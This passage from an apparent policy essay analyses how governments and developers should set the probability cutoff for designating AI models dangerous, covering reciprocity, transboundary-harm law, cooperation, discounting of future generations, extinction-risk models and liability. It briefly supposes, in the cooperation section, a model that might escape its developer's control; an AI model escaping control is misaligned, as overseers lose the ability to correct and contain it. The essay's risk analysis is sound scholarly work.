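The main argument for counting global damage is reciprocity. If each country counts only its own share of the damage from emissions, every country emits too much and all of them end up worse off. A country that counts everyone's damage might persuade others to do the same. Canada based its damage estimate on the Obama administration's global one, which fits this theory, but Canada may just have been using the best estimates available.

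Harm abroad also affects the home country, but the domestic figure left out what climate damage elsewhere would do to American supply chains, companies and military bases. Resources adds that many of the models are too coarse to isolate one country's damage accurately. These spillovers give even a selfish government a reason to count some foreign harm. If they raised the American share from 14% to 20% in the AI example, the cutoff would fall from 10% to 7.4%, still well above the global 2%.

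Fraas et al. (2023), in *Seven Recommendations for Pricing Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, recommend publishing both national and global figures. An AI regulator could likewise publish the cutoff that is best for its own citizens and the one that is best for everybody. If the probability that a model is dangerous fell between the two, officials would at least have to admit that they were imposing a risk on foreigners.

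Reciprocity may work differently for AI than for carbon emissions. Every country emits carbon, so each can offer the others some restraint. Only a few countries have frontier developers, which should make bargaining among them easier. Countries without them can't offer restraint, but they can offer money, market access or help with security.

### What the law requires of a host country

International law already limits how far a country may ignore harm to its neighbours. The classic case is the *Trail Smelter* arbitration between the United States and Canada. Sulphur dioxide from a privately owned smelter in Trail, British Columbia, blew across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1941 the tribunal ruled that no country may let its territory be used to cause such injury in another if the case is of "serious consequence" and the evidence of injury is "clear and convincing".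 Canada had to pay compensation, and the smelter had to operate under emission controls.

Later cases developed this into a duty of prevention. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that countries must use *due diligence*, meaning reasonable care, to stop activities on their territory from doing significant damage to another country's environment. They must also assess the risk before a dangerous project begins. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the court applied the duty to greenhouse gases and added that a country can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies.

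The International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts and codifies law, set out the duty in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. The articles cover lawful activities that carry a risk of significant physical harm abroad. That risk can be a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disastrous harm, so a lower probability can be enough when the harm would be more severe, much as under the cutoff rule. Under the articles, a country must require authorisation for such activities, assess the risk, notify the countries that might be harmed and consult them on preventive measures.

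Under the articles, countries that disagree about those measures should seek an "equitable balance of interests". The relevant factors include the size of the risk, the activity's benefits to the host, the cost of prevention and how much of that cost the threatened countries are willing to pay. A host that followed this advice would count foreign harm as well as domestic benefits, which would bring its cutoff much closer to the global one.

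Lawyers have begun to apply these ideas to AI. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that countries are already obliged to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They base this on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty doesn't excuse delay when the damage could be irreversible, and on the right to life in human rights law. An article in Just Security, an online law journal, claims more cautiously that countries "arguably" must take care when they allow AI agents to be developed and deployed on their territory. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, want urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI.

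The precautionary principle doesn't supply a cutoff. Druzin and colleagues note that most experts who warn of extinction call its probability unclear rather than high, and that the principle's exact legal limits are still disputed. If any non-zero risk triggered the duty to take precautions, a country would have to treat every model as dangerous. A country could also invoke the principle against declaring a capability dangerous if it thought the resulting delay might lead to deaths.

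#### Private companies, proof and enforcement

The duty falls on countries, but the developers are private companies. Under the commission's separate 2001 articles on state responsibility, a company's conduct normally counts as the country's own only if the government directs or controls it. Otherwise, another country would have to argue that the government failed to take reasonable care. The host country could answer that it had required tests and that the developer had reported finding no dangerous capability. The law doesn't specify how probable a capability must be before reasonable care requires action, so a host country with a 6% cutoff could claim to be as diligent as one with a 2% cutoff.

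A victim country would find it harder to prove its case than in Trail, where investigators could trace the fumes to one chimney. After an epidemic, it would have to show that someone had made the pathogen deliberately, that a particular model had helped, and that the host should have known it could. A criminal in a third country might have used a stolen copy of the model. The 2001 prevention articles cover only physical consequences, so some harms may fall outside them. They would probably cover a blackout that shut down hospitals, but might not cover a frozen payments system.

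Enforcement usually depends on the consent of the countries involved. Canada paid because it had agreed to arbitrate. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both countries accept its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts that jurisdiction in general. The 2001 prevention articles are not a treaty, but parts of them reflect customary law that binds every country.

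If the host in the running example had to compensate foreigners in full, its harm share would rise to 100% and its cutoff would fall to about 1.6%. This is slightly below the global cutoff, because the host would still ignore the losses that an over-designation causes abroad. If the host expected only a 10% chance of having to pay, its cutoff would fall only slightly, from 6% to 4.7%. The current chance is probably below 10%.

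### Why cooperation is hard

Countries can do better by agreement than by acting alone. Suppose four identical countries each host a model with a 4% probability of having a dangerous capability. Each country bears a quarter of the harm from every model. The country that designates a model bears 80% of the $1 billion loss, and the other three share the rest. The next table shows how one country's expected position changes relative to the case where no country designates a model.

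| | The other three designate | The other three don't |
|---|---|---|
| **This country designates** | $1.04 billion better off | $0.27 billion worse off |
| **This country doesn't** | $1.31 billion better off | No change |

All four gain over $1 billion if they all designate. But each does $0.27 billion better by staying out, whatever the others do, so nobody designates without enforcement (the *free-rider* problem).

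The incentives change if criminals can switch to whichever model lacks safeguards, because one country that stays out could then undo the benefit of the whole agreement. That country would lose $2 billion of its own protection to save $0.77 billion, so it would rather take part, as long as it trusted the others to do the same. This second case seems more realistic for misuse of models with similar abilities. The first fits better if each model poses a separate danger, for example because it might escape its developer's control.

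Anthropic has made a conditional promise that fits the second case. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, it will match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk, and delay its own models if necessary. It also wants countries to harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. Those rules include "standards of evidence", and harmonising these would come close to setting a common cutoff.

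An agreement could also make safeguards cheaper. Anthropic notes that developers under a credible safety regime wouldn't need to protect their model weights from one another, since each would apply the same precautions to a stolen copy. Security against the most capable states is among the most expensive safeguards, so relaxing it would lower *L* and therefore every country's cutoff.

Outsiders could also pay the host not to clear a model. In the earlier two-country example, the host saves $0.27 billion by clearing a model with a 4% probability, while the rest of the world loses $1.3 billion. If the rest of the world paid the host $0.5 billion not to clear it, both would be better off. The Montreal Protocol combines payments with penalties. Its fund helps poorer members give up ozone-destroying chemicals, and members restrict trade in those chemicals with countries that don't join. A similar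 AI agreement might limit non-members' access to customers or advanced chips.

#### Relocation

A host government may also fear that strict rules will drive developers away. Suppose a designation has a one in five chance of sending a project abroad, where no safeguards would apply, and the loss would cost the host $5 billion. The host's expected cost rises from $0.8 billion to $1.8 billion, while the safeguards prevent a fifth less harm. The host's cutoff therefore rises from 6% to about 17%. The global cutoff rises only to about 2.5%, because the new host gains most of what the old host loses.

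The fear that developers will move abroad may matter more than actual moves. A frontier developer needs huge data centres, a reliable electricity supply, advanced chips and scarce staff, and few countries could offer all of these quickly. But a company can pressure a government just by threatening to leave or to build its next data centre elsewhere.

Governments can weaken the threat of relocation by applying their rules to every model sold in the country, wherever the developer is based. A developer that moved abroad to escape the rules would then also have to give up the market. This works best for large markets, and it does nothing about models that the developer uses only internally or whose weights anyone can download.

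Companies can also stay where they are and vary their products by country. Another article in Just Security describes how xAI responded when its chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people. Officials in Brazil, the European Union and California demanded changes, and xAI blocked such images only where they were illegal. Blocking by country can protect people from some insulting or degrading content, but a pathogen made where the rules are weakest would still spread to countries with stricter ones.

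#### Verification

Countries are unlikely to keep an agreement if they suspect the others of cheating. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that allow independent audits. An inspector can check whether a developer ran a test or put a security control in place.

An agreed cutoff is hard to check because it applies to a judgement about how likely a model is to have the capability. A government that had agreed to a 2% cutoff, and thought a model had a 5% chance of having the capability, could report 1.5% and clear the model. An agreement could instead set a pass mark on a shared test, which leaves less room for cheating. But the countries would have to keep renegotiating the mark as models improve, and stop developers from training models to do well on that test.

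### What governments have agreed so far

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union said they would define common thresholds at which frontier AI risks become intolerable before the next summit, as Raman and colleagues recount. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, ended without them. In September 2025, more than 200 scientists and politicians called for binding global limits by 2026, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, according to *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025). A ban on a use doesn't require estimating whether a capability is present, so it doesn't need a cutoff.

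In September 2026, the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed the most relevant proposal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The joint statement calls for mandatory testing before release, coordinated standards and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could verify compliance and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". It doesn't specify who would decide that a model had crossed a threshold, or how sure they would have to be.

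The original signatories included Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore, but neither the United States nor China. This is roughly what the share formula predicts, because countries with a small stake in frontier developers should want more caution than the countries that host them. The evidence is weak, though, because some signatories have AI companies and governments have many other reasons to sign or avoid a joint statement.

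The United States and China have focused on talking to each other. At a summit in Washington that September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, although CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that they also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The dialogue is intended partly to let them share methods of testing models and warn each other directly of serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

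Shared tests would help the two governments agree on how likely a capability is, but not on how likely it must be before they act. Direct warnings help more after something has gone wrong, when they could limit the damage and so reduce *H*.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November 2026 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of the measures reported from these meetings sets a common capability threshold or cutoff.

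Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Xi called for more cooperation on safety while Trump rejected global regulation. Trump objected that global rules could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. Those limits may slow a rival, but they also give China less reason to trust an agreement that would slow its developers further.

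Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. A crisis would make governments raise their estimates of *H*, which would lower every country's cutoff, but it wouldn't change how the harm is shared. A host that bears 80% of the loss and 25% of the harm would still have an odds cutoff 3.2 times the world's.

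## How far should the interests of future generations lower the cutoff?

A global cutoff counts losses in every country, but the losses counted so far fall almost entirely on people already alive. A missed capability could also leave later generations a poorer or more dangerous world, and in the worst case it could prevent them from being born. How much this adds to *H* depends on how much weight their welfare gets and on whether never existing counts as a loss.

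### Discounting

Economists usually give a future loss less weight than the same loss today. The *discount rate*, *r*, is the rate at which that weight falls each year. The Ramsey formula, named after the British philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey, splits it into parts:

*r* = *δ* + *η* × *g*

Here *δ* (delta) is *pure time preference*, the rate at which welfare counts for less merely because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is *g*, and *η* (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If *η* is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich, and if *η* is 2 it is worth a quarter as much. (This is the same number as the "relative risk aversion" used earlier for concentrated losses.)

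The best-known argument over these numbers is between two economists of climate change, Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus.

| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (*δ*) | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| *η* | 1 | 2 |
| Growth (*g*) | 1.3% | 2% |
| Discount rate (*r*) | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Value today of a $1 trillion loss in 100 years | $249 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Weight on a person's welfare in 100 years (*δ* only) | 90% | 23% |

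The last row differs from the one above it because *η* × *g* applies to money. Richer people get less out of an extra dollar, but they don't lose any less by dying. Discounting future deaths at the full rate for money, without also raising the dollar value of a life as incomes grow, gives those deaths much less weight than even Nordhaus's *δ* implies.

The choice of discount rate matters less for most AI disasters than the table suggests, because people worry about disasters in the next decade or two. If the catastrophe in the running example came ten years after the decision, discounting all of *H* as money would raise the social cutoff from 2% to 2.2% at Stern's rate and 3.3% at Nordhaus's. If it came 100 years after the decision, the cutoffs would be 7.4% and 81%.

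The interests of later generations begin to affect the cutoff when a catastrophe does lasting damage. Suppose the catastrophe also cost the world $20 billion a year forever. Those losses are worth about $1.4 trillion today at a discount rate of 1.4% and $360 billion at 5.5%. A 5% chance of them lowers the cutoff to 0.8% at the lower rate and 1.4% at the higher rate, a difference of less than a factor of two.

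#### The dispute over *δ*

Ramsey thought *δ* should be zero. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), he called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Stern took the same view in his 2006 review for the British government, and set *δ* at 0.1% only to allow for the chance that something destroys humanity.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people who discount for time usually have other reasons in mind, such as that distant effects are often less certain, later people may be richer, and money invested now will grow. These reasons justify giving some future losses less weight, but none applies to every loss at the same yearly rate, so Parfit wanted analysts to account for each reason directly. He allowed that people may favour their own children over distant descendants, but not when they are inflicting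 grave harm. Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen later pointed out that at a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years.

Nordhaus replied that the discount rate should fit how people save and what investments earn. Invested at 5.5%, $4.7 billion grows to $1 trillion in a century, so spending more than $4.7 billion today to prevent a $1 trillion loss a century from now would leave later people worse off than investing the money for them. Suppose, he added, that scientists found a flaw in the climate that would cost 0.1% of consumption every year, starting two centuries from now. He calculated that on Stern's assumptions, which include a very low *δ*, the world should give up 56% of one year's consumption today to fix it.

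Nordhaus's point about investment is strong for losses that money can compensate. It is weaker when nobody sets the money aside, and it fails when no one will be alive to receive it. Government practice is closer to Nordhaus's view than to Ramsey's. According to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, American agencies have used discount rates from 2% to 7%, partly because people prefer to receive benefits sooner.

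### Extinction and who counts

Discounting compares the welfare of people at different dates, so it assumes that people will exist at the later date. After extinction there are no such people, and the formula has no growth rate to use. Stern's *δ* is an estimate of the yearly risk of extinction, so a safeguard that reduces this risk also changes the discount rate.

Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because survivors of the first could rebuild a civilisation that might last for millions of years. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers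 asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. Because the answers changed so much with the prompt, they are a poor basis for a precise number, but they suggest that many people care about the future once they think about it.

On the *total view*, an outcome is better if it contains more total welfare, so preventing a good life from starting is a loss. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist aren't worse off. Extinction is then terrible because it kills everyone alive, but the absence of future generations doesn't make it any worse.

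The catastrophe in the running example kills 100,000 people and doesn't threaten extinction. Suppose the safeguards would also prevent a 1 in 1.6 million chance of extinction when the capability is present, and that humanity would otherwise continue at 8 billion people for another 8,000 years. That would add about 800 billion people, 100 times the number now alive. Valuing each life at $10 million with no discounting, the two views give very different results.

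| What counts | *H* | Social cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| The original catastrophe only | $50 billion | 2.0% |
| Also the deaths of everyone alive (person-affecting view) | $100 billion | 1.0% |
| Also the lives of future people (total view) | $5.1 trillion | 0.02% |

In the last row, *H* is about 100 times its original size and *L* is unchanged, so the cutoff falls from 2% to 0.02%. If *L* had also grown a hundredfold, the cutoff would still be 2%. *L* could grow that much if an over-designation permanently held back medicine or wealth for later generations. Concern for future people therefore lowers the cutoff only if the ratio of *H* to *L* is higher for them than for people today.

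A cutoff of 0.02% would be demanding but not absurd. With a 2% cutoff, the developer with a 10% prior from the earlier examples could clear its model after one failed campaign by expert attackers. With a 0.02% cutoff, it would need three independent failed campaigns.

The total view's result also depends on how long humanity would otherwise survive. If other dangers carried a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, the expected future would be about 1,000 years instead of 8,000, and the cutoff would be 0.14%. Pessimists about humanity's prospects have less reason to count on a vast future, unless they think surviving this century would make later ones safer.

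Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, finds a similar dependence when asking whether faster science is worth the added danger of engineered pandemics. In one version of the model, which uses extinction forecasts from biosecurity and other experts, faster science is no longer worthwhile once the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of today's total welfare. Experienced forecasters who weren't specialists gave extinction risks about 140 times lower, and with their figures the future would have to be worth enormously more to make faster science a mistake. So a reader who has decided how much future generations matter can still face a large disagreement about the probabilities.

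Both views have awkward consequences. The total view implies that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, happy one, which Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*. Person-affecting views face his *non-identity problem*. A big policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations different people exist. Someone born into a ruined world in 2200 would never have been born otherwise, so on a strict person-affecting view the ruin isn't worse for them. Such a view would also exclude most lasting damage from *H*, which few people would accept.

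One intermediate position is to give a possible future life 1% of the weight of a present one, which would make the cutoff 0.7% in the example above. Another is to average welfare across people instead of adding it up, which avoids the repugnant conclusion but can favour keeping the population small.

### What economic models find

Several economists have calculated how much extinction risk a planner should accept for the benefits of AI. Their answers range from about one in 100,000 to more than one in two.

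*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) considers a planner who can either adopt AI or permanently do without it. AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. In a second version, it also halves the yearly risk of dying from other causes, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) considers a planner who can let AI take over the economy's decisions. Doing so raises growth from 1.75% to 30% if the AI's goals match human welfare and causes immediate extinction if they don't.

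| Risk aversion | Jones: faster growth | Jones: faster growth and half the mortality | Growiec and Prettner |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 (log utility) | 35% | 57% | 45% |
| 1.5 | | | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | |

These figures are the largest acceptable probabilities of extinction, not cutoffs for the probability that a model has a capability.

Risk aversion makes the biggest difference. With log utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare, however rich people already are, so explosive growth is worth a gamble with everyone's life. When risk aversion is above 1, welfare has a ceiling. Even infinite consumption starting at once would raise the acceptable risk in Jones's model only from 1.9% to 2.6% at a risk aversion of 3. (Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a set of slides, rounds the results for 2 and 3 to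 "2% or less", although the working paper has 4.9% for 2.)

That ceiling doesn't apply to the benefit of living longer. To a person deciding for themselves, dying of cancer is as bad as dying in an AI catastrophe, so a large cut in cancer risk can make up for a large risk of catastrophe. Jones acknowledges that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people would disagree.

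The two models give very different results at a risk aversion of 2, mostly because they make different assumptions about how good life already is. Jones sets the value of a year of life at six years' consumption, or about $250,000, to match the American value of a statistical life. Growiec and Prettner measure welfare relative to the level of consumption at which people die, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. At a risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption, so people have almost nothing left to gain from getting richer. Using Jones's figure of six in the same formulas raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%, so the 0.28% is much weaker evidence for extreme caution than it looks. Under log utility, the two assumptions about the value of life are much closer, and so are the results.

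Who decides could matter as much as the right level of risk aversion. Growiec and Prettner suspect that a few political leaders and company heads will make the choice, and that these people are unusually willing to risk human extinction. A chief executive with log utility could see the same evidence as a cautious public, care equally about everyone's welfare, and still accept a one in three chance of extinction.

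#### Caring more about the future can raise the acceptable risk

In Jones's model, a planner who discounts the future less accepts less extinction risk if AI only makes people richer. With infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, and the acceptable risk approaches zero as the rate does. But if AI also halves mortality, the same lower rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too. Giving them more weight therefore increases the benefit of AI as well as the loss from extinction.

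Jones gives a simpler version. If the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live, the population doubles. Someone who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction in exchange for that doubling.

This is the case in which *L* grows along with *H*, but we can infer little from it about designation, because Jones's planner chooses between AI now and no AI ever. A designation usually adds safeguards or a delay, and people can still gain the longer lives afterward. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until research has made the technology safer.

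Growiec and Prettner's results show that discounting can make even certain extinction acceptable if it is far enough away. Their planner won't accept more than a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction, but will accept certain extinction at least 196 years from now, because at a 3% discount rate everything after that date makes up only 0.28% of the total value. At a 0.2% rate, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it were more than 3,500 years away.

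#### How much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much to spend on reducing its extinction risk. The baseline is a 1% chance of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If the planner gives no weight to future people, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises optimal spending to 29.5%.

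The numbers are high because, at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth more than a year's GDP per person.

Nobody knows how well the spending would work, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of prevention and the value of life. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile in 65% of them, again without counting future people. In 33% the best amount was zero, because the risk was tiny or the money would do little to reduce it. Counting one future generation raises the first figure to 84% and lowers the second to 15%.

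This is the same comparison as in the designation rule. By Jones's approximate formula, the first dollar spent on prevention is worthwhile in the baseline if the risk of extinction is above about 0.33%. Counting one future generation triples the value at stake and lowers that threshold to 0.11%. The model's estimate of how effective spending is is a guess, as it is for most AI safeguards. A fivefold error in that estimate would move the threshold as much as counting several future generations.

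### Prevention without longtermism

*Longtermism* is the view that making the long-run future go well should be a priority now. Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to it but argue that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all.

They make their case with a cost-benefit calculation for the United States. They propose a decade of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, which they estimate would cost less than $400 billion. They assume the measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Since the world will have fewer than 9 billion people, each American's risk of death would fall by at least five ninths of that amount, saving about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the low end of the transport department's range, those lives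 are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans alive in 2025.

Most of these assumptions are deliberately unfavourable to prevention. With a 3% discount rate, $11.8 million per life and a reduction of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley think more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. The reduction is the weak point because it rests on their judgement, not on any measurement. On the cautious figures, the measures cost more than their benefits are worth if they lower the risk by less than about 0.06 points.

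Shulman and Thornley also think that one popular longtermist argument demands too much. It implies that, because losing all future generations would be an overwhelming loss, a government should impose extreme sacrifices on living people for minute reductions in the risk. The government might cut pensions and medical care to build self-sufficient underground colonies, and voters would soon remove it. Shulman and Thornley expect the extra spending to achieve fairly little anyway, because a government using ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already have funded the best measures. Suppose safer research and early detection of new pathogens would each halve a 1% risk. Whichever comes first removes half a percentage point, and the other then removes only a quarter of a point.

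In their scheme, the weight given to future generations depends on how much living people are willing to pay to protect them. If each American would give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on measures such as refuges, which would save few people now but might allow humanity to recover. In the running example, this approach lowers the cutoff only slightly. If concern for later generations made people willing to pay 10% more to prevent the harm, *H* would rise to $55 billion and the cutoff would fall from 2% to 1.8%.

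This is a sound guide to what a democracy will accept, but it makes future people's claims depend on how much the living happen to care about them. Extinction may also be especially bad for reasons that don't depend on trillions of possible lives, such as the loss of everything earlier generations built. Such reasons are less likely to justify extreme sacrifices, but they are hard to express in money.

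The running example's social cutoff of 2% is also calculated without counting any future people, so someone who rejects longtermism completely can still think that the developer waits too long.

### Delay also costs lives

About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would prevent some of those deaths, *L* should include the deaths that any delay causes.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general argument for putting a lower risk of extinction ahead of faster technological progress. If humanity could eventually settle other galaxies, each second of delay means the loss of an enormous number of possible lives. But the future could last for billions of years, so a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. Bostrom calculated that, on the total view, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more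 than 10 million years.

The delay worth accepting is shorter if humanity's future is shorter. If humanity has 8,000 years left, one percentage point is worth a delay of 80 years, and the 1 in 1.6 million chance in the example above is worth less than two days. So even on the total view, a designation that held back all of civilisation could do more harm than good.

Delay is much worse on person-affecting views, because people alive today will die while they wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing AI far more capable than humans to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Considering only people who already exist, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He cautions in an opening note that other important factors would need to be considered, and that he left the impersonal perspective for future work.

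In the running example, the cutoff is sensitive to delays in life-saving technology. Suppose an over-designation delays by one day a technology that would prevent 1% of all deaths. About 1,600 more people would die, a loss of $16 billion if each life is valued at $10 million. *L* would rise to about $17 billion, and if a correct designation caused the same delay, the social cutoff would rise from 2% to about 35%.

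That is a serious objection to careless delay, but it applies only when a designation delays the medical benefits. OpenAI released Astra two days after designating it as Critical, and a block on dangerous cyberattacks needn't slow down a cancer researcher. Blocking nearly all biology questions, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, is more likely to slow that research. People alive today could also die in a catastrophe. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the case for rushing "abhorrent" in present circumstances and worries, at 58, that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

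### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

If the future is large enough, almost any probability of losing it outweighs any ordinary cost. Suppose it could contain a trillion trillion people, each worth $10 million. Safeguards that cost $1 billion would then be worthwhile if they had a 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> chance of preventing extinction. Nobody can rule out a chance that small even for safeguards on a spam filter, so developers would have to designate every capability as dangerous. Philosophers use the term *fanaticism* for letting tiny probabilities of vast outcomes decide every choice. Weitzman's dismal theorem has a similar implication, derived from heavy-tailed losses.

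A fair calculation would include the same sort of chance on the other side, such as a tiny probability that the delayed model would have found the one idea that saved humanity from an asteroid. Then *L* is astronomical too, and the cutoff depends on the ratio of two numbers that nobody can estimate. The rule no longer implies that developers must designate everything, but it doesn't give a usable cutoff either.

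Another response is to ignore probabilities below some limit, but this is dangerous when applied to one model at a time. If 1,000 models each carry an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, a developer could dismiss each risk even though the chance of at least one disaster is almost 10%. A regulator using such a limit would have to apply it to the combined risk its policy allows across many models.

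One can also cap the value of the future, so that beyond some point more people add little. This keeps the cutoff above zero and fits many people's belief that a trillion trillion lives are not a trillion times as important as a trillion. The choice of cap largely determines the cutoff, as it did for Weitzman. With *L* at $1 billion and a 1 in 1.6 million chance of extinction, a cap of ten times the value of everyone now alive gives a cutoff of about 0.2%, and a cap of 1,000 times that value gives about 0.002%.

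### People who cannot consent or sue

Future people can't agree to a risk, vote against it or pay the developer to be more careful. If they are harmed, they can't sue a company that closed before they were born, and if they are never born because of the harm, no one can bring a claim for them. Even a law that made developers pay for all harm to living people would leave out the part of *H* that falls on future people. In the total-view example, that part is 98% of the harm. A developer that paid for the other 2%, and still bore half the loss from over-designation, would have a cutoff of about 0.5%, compared with the social cutoff of 0.02%.

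A rule against imposing risks on people who haven't agreed to them would forbid both proceeding and delaying, so it doesn't determine how low the cutoff should be. Future people can't consent to either choice, and they might well have wanted the cures that a delay would postpone.

A government can appoint someone to speak for future generations. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions. A similar official for AI could challenge a developer's estimate of *H*, but would still have to decide how much to count a life that may never begin.

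## Can legal liability correct the developer's cutoff?

Many of a developer's living victims could sue it, though future people can't. If courts make the developer pay for the harm it causes, it has to count that harm as its own. In the formula, expected damages raise *b*, the developer's share of the harm from a missed capability. The next table shows the effect in the running example, where an over-designation costs the developer $0.5 billion.

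| What the developer pays | Its expected loss from a missed capability | Its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No damages | $1 billion | 33% |
| Damages, until it has lost $200 billion of a $1 trillion catastrophe | $10 billion | 4.8% |
| Damages that bring its share of *H* up to its share of *L* | $25 billion | 2.0% |
| Damages for all of the harm | $50 billion | 1.0% |

Full damages would lower the developer's cutoff to 1%, below the social cutoff of 2%, because the developer would bear all of *H* but only half of *L*. A court could make the cutoffs match by limiting damages to $25 billion, but courts don't do this, since ordinary damages are meant to compensate victims in full. Still, designating a model with a probability between 1% and 2% wastes at most about $0.5 billion in expectation, far less than the roughly $16 billion expected cost of clearing one with a probability just below 33%.

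### Negligence and strict liability

The table assumes *strict liability*, where the developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under *negligence*, the usual rule for accidents, the developer pays only if it took less than reasonable care.

American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident times the loss. The cutoff rule is this formula applied to designation. A court that had accurate figures and counted everyone's costs would find a developer negligent for clearing any model above 2%, so the developer would choose a cutoff of exactly 2% to avoid paying damages. If the court thought that reasonable companies wait until 20%, perhaps because most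 of the industry does, the developer would wait until 20% too.

Weil prefers strict liability because courts would not have to judge what care a highly technical field requires. He adds that negligence law requires only established safety practices, so it gives companies little reason to invent better ones. Courts could adopt strict liability by treating the training and release of advanced models as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, a category that already includes blasting with explosives. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he explains that a judge would decide whether a particular company's activity qualifies.

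Strict liability also affects whether a company builds a model at all. Suppose, as before, that the safeguards halve a 10% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. A solvent developer would expect to pay $100 billion in damages for a dangerous model without safeguards and $50 billion for one with them. The difference determines the cutoff, but the developer might drop the project because of the $50 billion it would still expect to pay with safeguards. Dropping it is good for society only if the model's benefits to everyone are smaller than the expected harm.

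### Why a developer would pay less than the full harm

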